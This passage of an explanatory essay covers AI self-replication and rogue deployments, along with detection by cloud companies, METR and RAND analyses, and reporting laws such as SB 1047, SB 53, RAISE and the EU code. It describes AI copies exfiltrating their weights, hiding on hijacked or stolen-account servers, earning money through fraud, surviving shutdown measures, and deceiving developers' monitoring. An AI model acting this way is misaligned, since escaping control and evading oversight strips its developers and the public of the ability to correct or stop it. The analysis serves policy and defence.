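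On a hijacked machine, the copy pays no rent and faces no identity check.

### Checks by cloud companies

A cloud company knows who pays for a machine and can see how much work it does, so it may be the first outsider able to notice a copy running on a rented machine. Banks have long had to check the identity of new customers (*know your customer* rules), and some lawmakers want similar rules for computing power. In the RepliBench tests of 2025, models struggled to pass such checks, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists them, along with persistent deployment, among the remaining barriers to replication.

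California came close to making such checks compulsory. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, would have applied to operators of large computing clusters. If a customer used enough computing power to train one of the very large models the bill covered, the operator would have had to assess whether the customer intended to do so. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the operator would also have had to be able to shut down any resources the customer was using for that training.

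Merely running a copy would not have triggered these checks. Until 2027, the bill set the threshold for a newly trained model at more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-122B on two H100 chips. Each chip performs about 10^15 operations per second in a common number format, so the two would need about 1,600 years to reach 10^26.

A federal proposal from January 2024 also dealt mainly with training. It would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models with dangerous capabilities. Checking every customer's identity would make it harder for a copy to rent even a small server, unless it had a stolen account or a human helper.

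Cloud companies could look for copies instead of unusual customers, but this is difficult. A hash would reveal an unaltered stolen model among a customer's files if the company was allowed to search them and the customer hadn't encrypted them. Finding an open-weight model such as Qwen wouldn't be evidence of an unconstrained copy, since many honest customers run the same files. Confidential computing could also hide a stolen model from the cloud company.

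The remaining way to recognise a copy is by its behaviour. A provider can investigate a machine that scans other networks, draws complaints or is paid for with a stolen card. It can then suspend the account to stop the copy and save the disk for investigators.

### METR's analysis of rogue replication

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024) sets out METR's view of what might happen if AI agents outside human control began to multiply. The agents would earn money, perhaps through email fraud, and spend it on computing power for more copies. To avoid shutdown, they could spread over many small, hidden groups of machines. Clymer and colleagues found no decisive barrier to the agents multiplying until they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people.

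This was a chain of estimates, and a failure at any step would have broken it. The Palisade experiments of 2026 have since shown that agents can carry out the copying step against weakly protected machines. No experiment has shown a copy earning enough to support itself while companies and police try to stop it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a *rogue deployment*, which is an earlier stage of the problem. METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to private information about how the companies monitored them.

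METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them highly robust against security measures. It expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months. The break-in at Hugging Face in July suggests that METR was right not to treat the danger as remote.

The companies took part voluntarily, which limits the report somewhat. Each could leave without public notice until it approved the release of its private information, and could redact that information afterwards. METR also acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to its main conclusion.

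A developer that finds a rogue deployment on its own machines can cut the power. It has no such control over a copy running elsewhere, and often nobody else does either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown across the many organisations whose systems a population of copies might use. The organisation that first deployed the agent may think it has shut down every instance when some are still running and taking actions that others can trace back to it.

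Police have experience with hijacked computers. In August 2023, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had taken over Qakbot, a network of more than 700,000 infected computers, and instructed those computers to download a program that removed the malware. This worked because the computers received commands from servers whose traffic the FBI could redirect. An AI copy with its own weights doesn't need commands from any server, so investigators might have to find and clean each machine separately.

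They would also have to work out where the copies came from. In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need, because the right international response depended on it.

### Global measures against a rogue AI

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. Preparing for the second kind means investing in resilience immediately, to limit what an AI could attack.

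*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines how costly the response might be. It considers three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice against an AI that has spread around the world and threatens human well-being or the survival of the US government. Where the targets are known, Vermeer thinks more local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, would probably be better.

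A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can induce damaging voltages in electronics. The pulse would reach at least three-quarters of its maximum strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

Even then, the copies might survive. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the field tenfold, and data centres may offer considerable protection too. The pulses could destroy the power grids and communications that people would need to respond. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

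One way to shut down the internet would be to target the *domain name system*, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, operate its 13 root servers. If all 13 servers stopped, stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day. An AI could keep communicating for longer by storing numerical addresses and using them directly.

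Another method would be to persuade or force the largest network companies to stop announcing the routes that data should take. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other routes. Cutting the physical connections would be slower still, because there are more than 1,500 active exchange points where networks meet, more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many private links and satellites.

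An internet shutdown would at best stop copies from spreading and coordinating. People would still have to find and remove them, without the internet to help organise the search. Payments, emergency services and industrial control systems could fail in the meantime.

**Other AI programs.** *Digital vermin* would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. A *hunter-killer* AI would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It could use entire data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the machines it had hijacked. But a hunter-killer with enough freedom to defeat the rogue AI might itself escape control. Vermeer considers this approach relatively more likely to work than the other two, but highly speculative.

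Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable and that governments should agree on plans before a crisis. Many countries could then shut down data centres and networks within their own borders at the same time, which would cause less damage than a single global measure. A nuclear detonation would be out of proportion to a smaller incident, such as one involving a purchasing agent. The practical response to such incidents is still to close accounts and clean machines one at a time.

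### What the law requires

SB 1047 would have required developers, before they began training a covered model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The bill defined this as stopping the model's training, and stopping the model and all its derivatives if they were "controlled by a developer". Unmodified copies counted as derivatives, but the shutdown requirement would not have covered a stolen copy because the developer would no longer control it.

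The restriction made sense, because a developer can't switch off a machine it can't reach. To deal with copies on such machines, the bill required developers to take reasonable precautions against theft and to report any theft or escape of weights that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The deadline for reporting was 72 hours, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

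A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* calls the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI models. It has applied since January 2026 and contains no shutdown duty. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers must report any of these *critical safety incidents*:

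- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it

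Suppose the purchasing agent copies itself to another server and spends $100,000, but nobody gets hurt. SB 53 wouldn't require the developer to report the escape unless the agent had also deceived the developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself across several machines in the Palisade experiment, is almost certainly well below this threshold. The legislature acknowledged that less advanced models might one day need further legislation.

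Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish how they protect unreleased weights and how they manage the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025, like SB 1047, treated the theft or escape of weights as a safety incident if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Amendments in 2026 brought the law much closer to SB 53 but kept a 72-hour reporting deadline.

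The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is the only one of these documents that explicitly mentions self-exfiltration. The code is voluntary and offers developers of the most powerful models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to protect their weights against theft, including by the models themselves. They also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration or self-exfiltration of weights, within five days. The Act itself still requires developers that haven't signed to protect their models and report serious incidents without undue delay, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce these requirements since August 2026.

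| Law or code | Status in December 2026 | Must the developer report an escape in which nobody is hurt? | Usual deadline | Must it shut down a copy it doesn't control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | Yes, if the escape demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm | 72 hours | No |
| SB 53 | In force | Usually not | 15 days | No |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Probably not, in most cases | 72 hours | No |
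| EU code of practice | In use, voluntary | Yes, if it is a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No |

These deadlines are long compared with the speed of copying. At the speed seen in the Palisade experiments, one agent could make well over a hundred copies in the five days that the European code allows, even if none of the copies copied itself. The developer would have to alert banks, cloud companies and other developers within minutes to stop the copies in time, and none of the four documents sets a deadline for these alerts.
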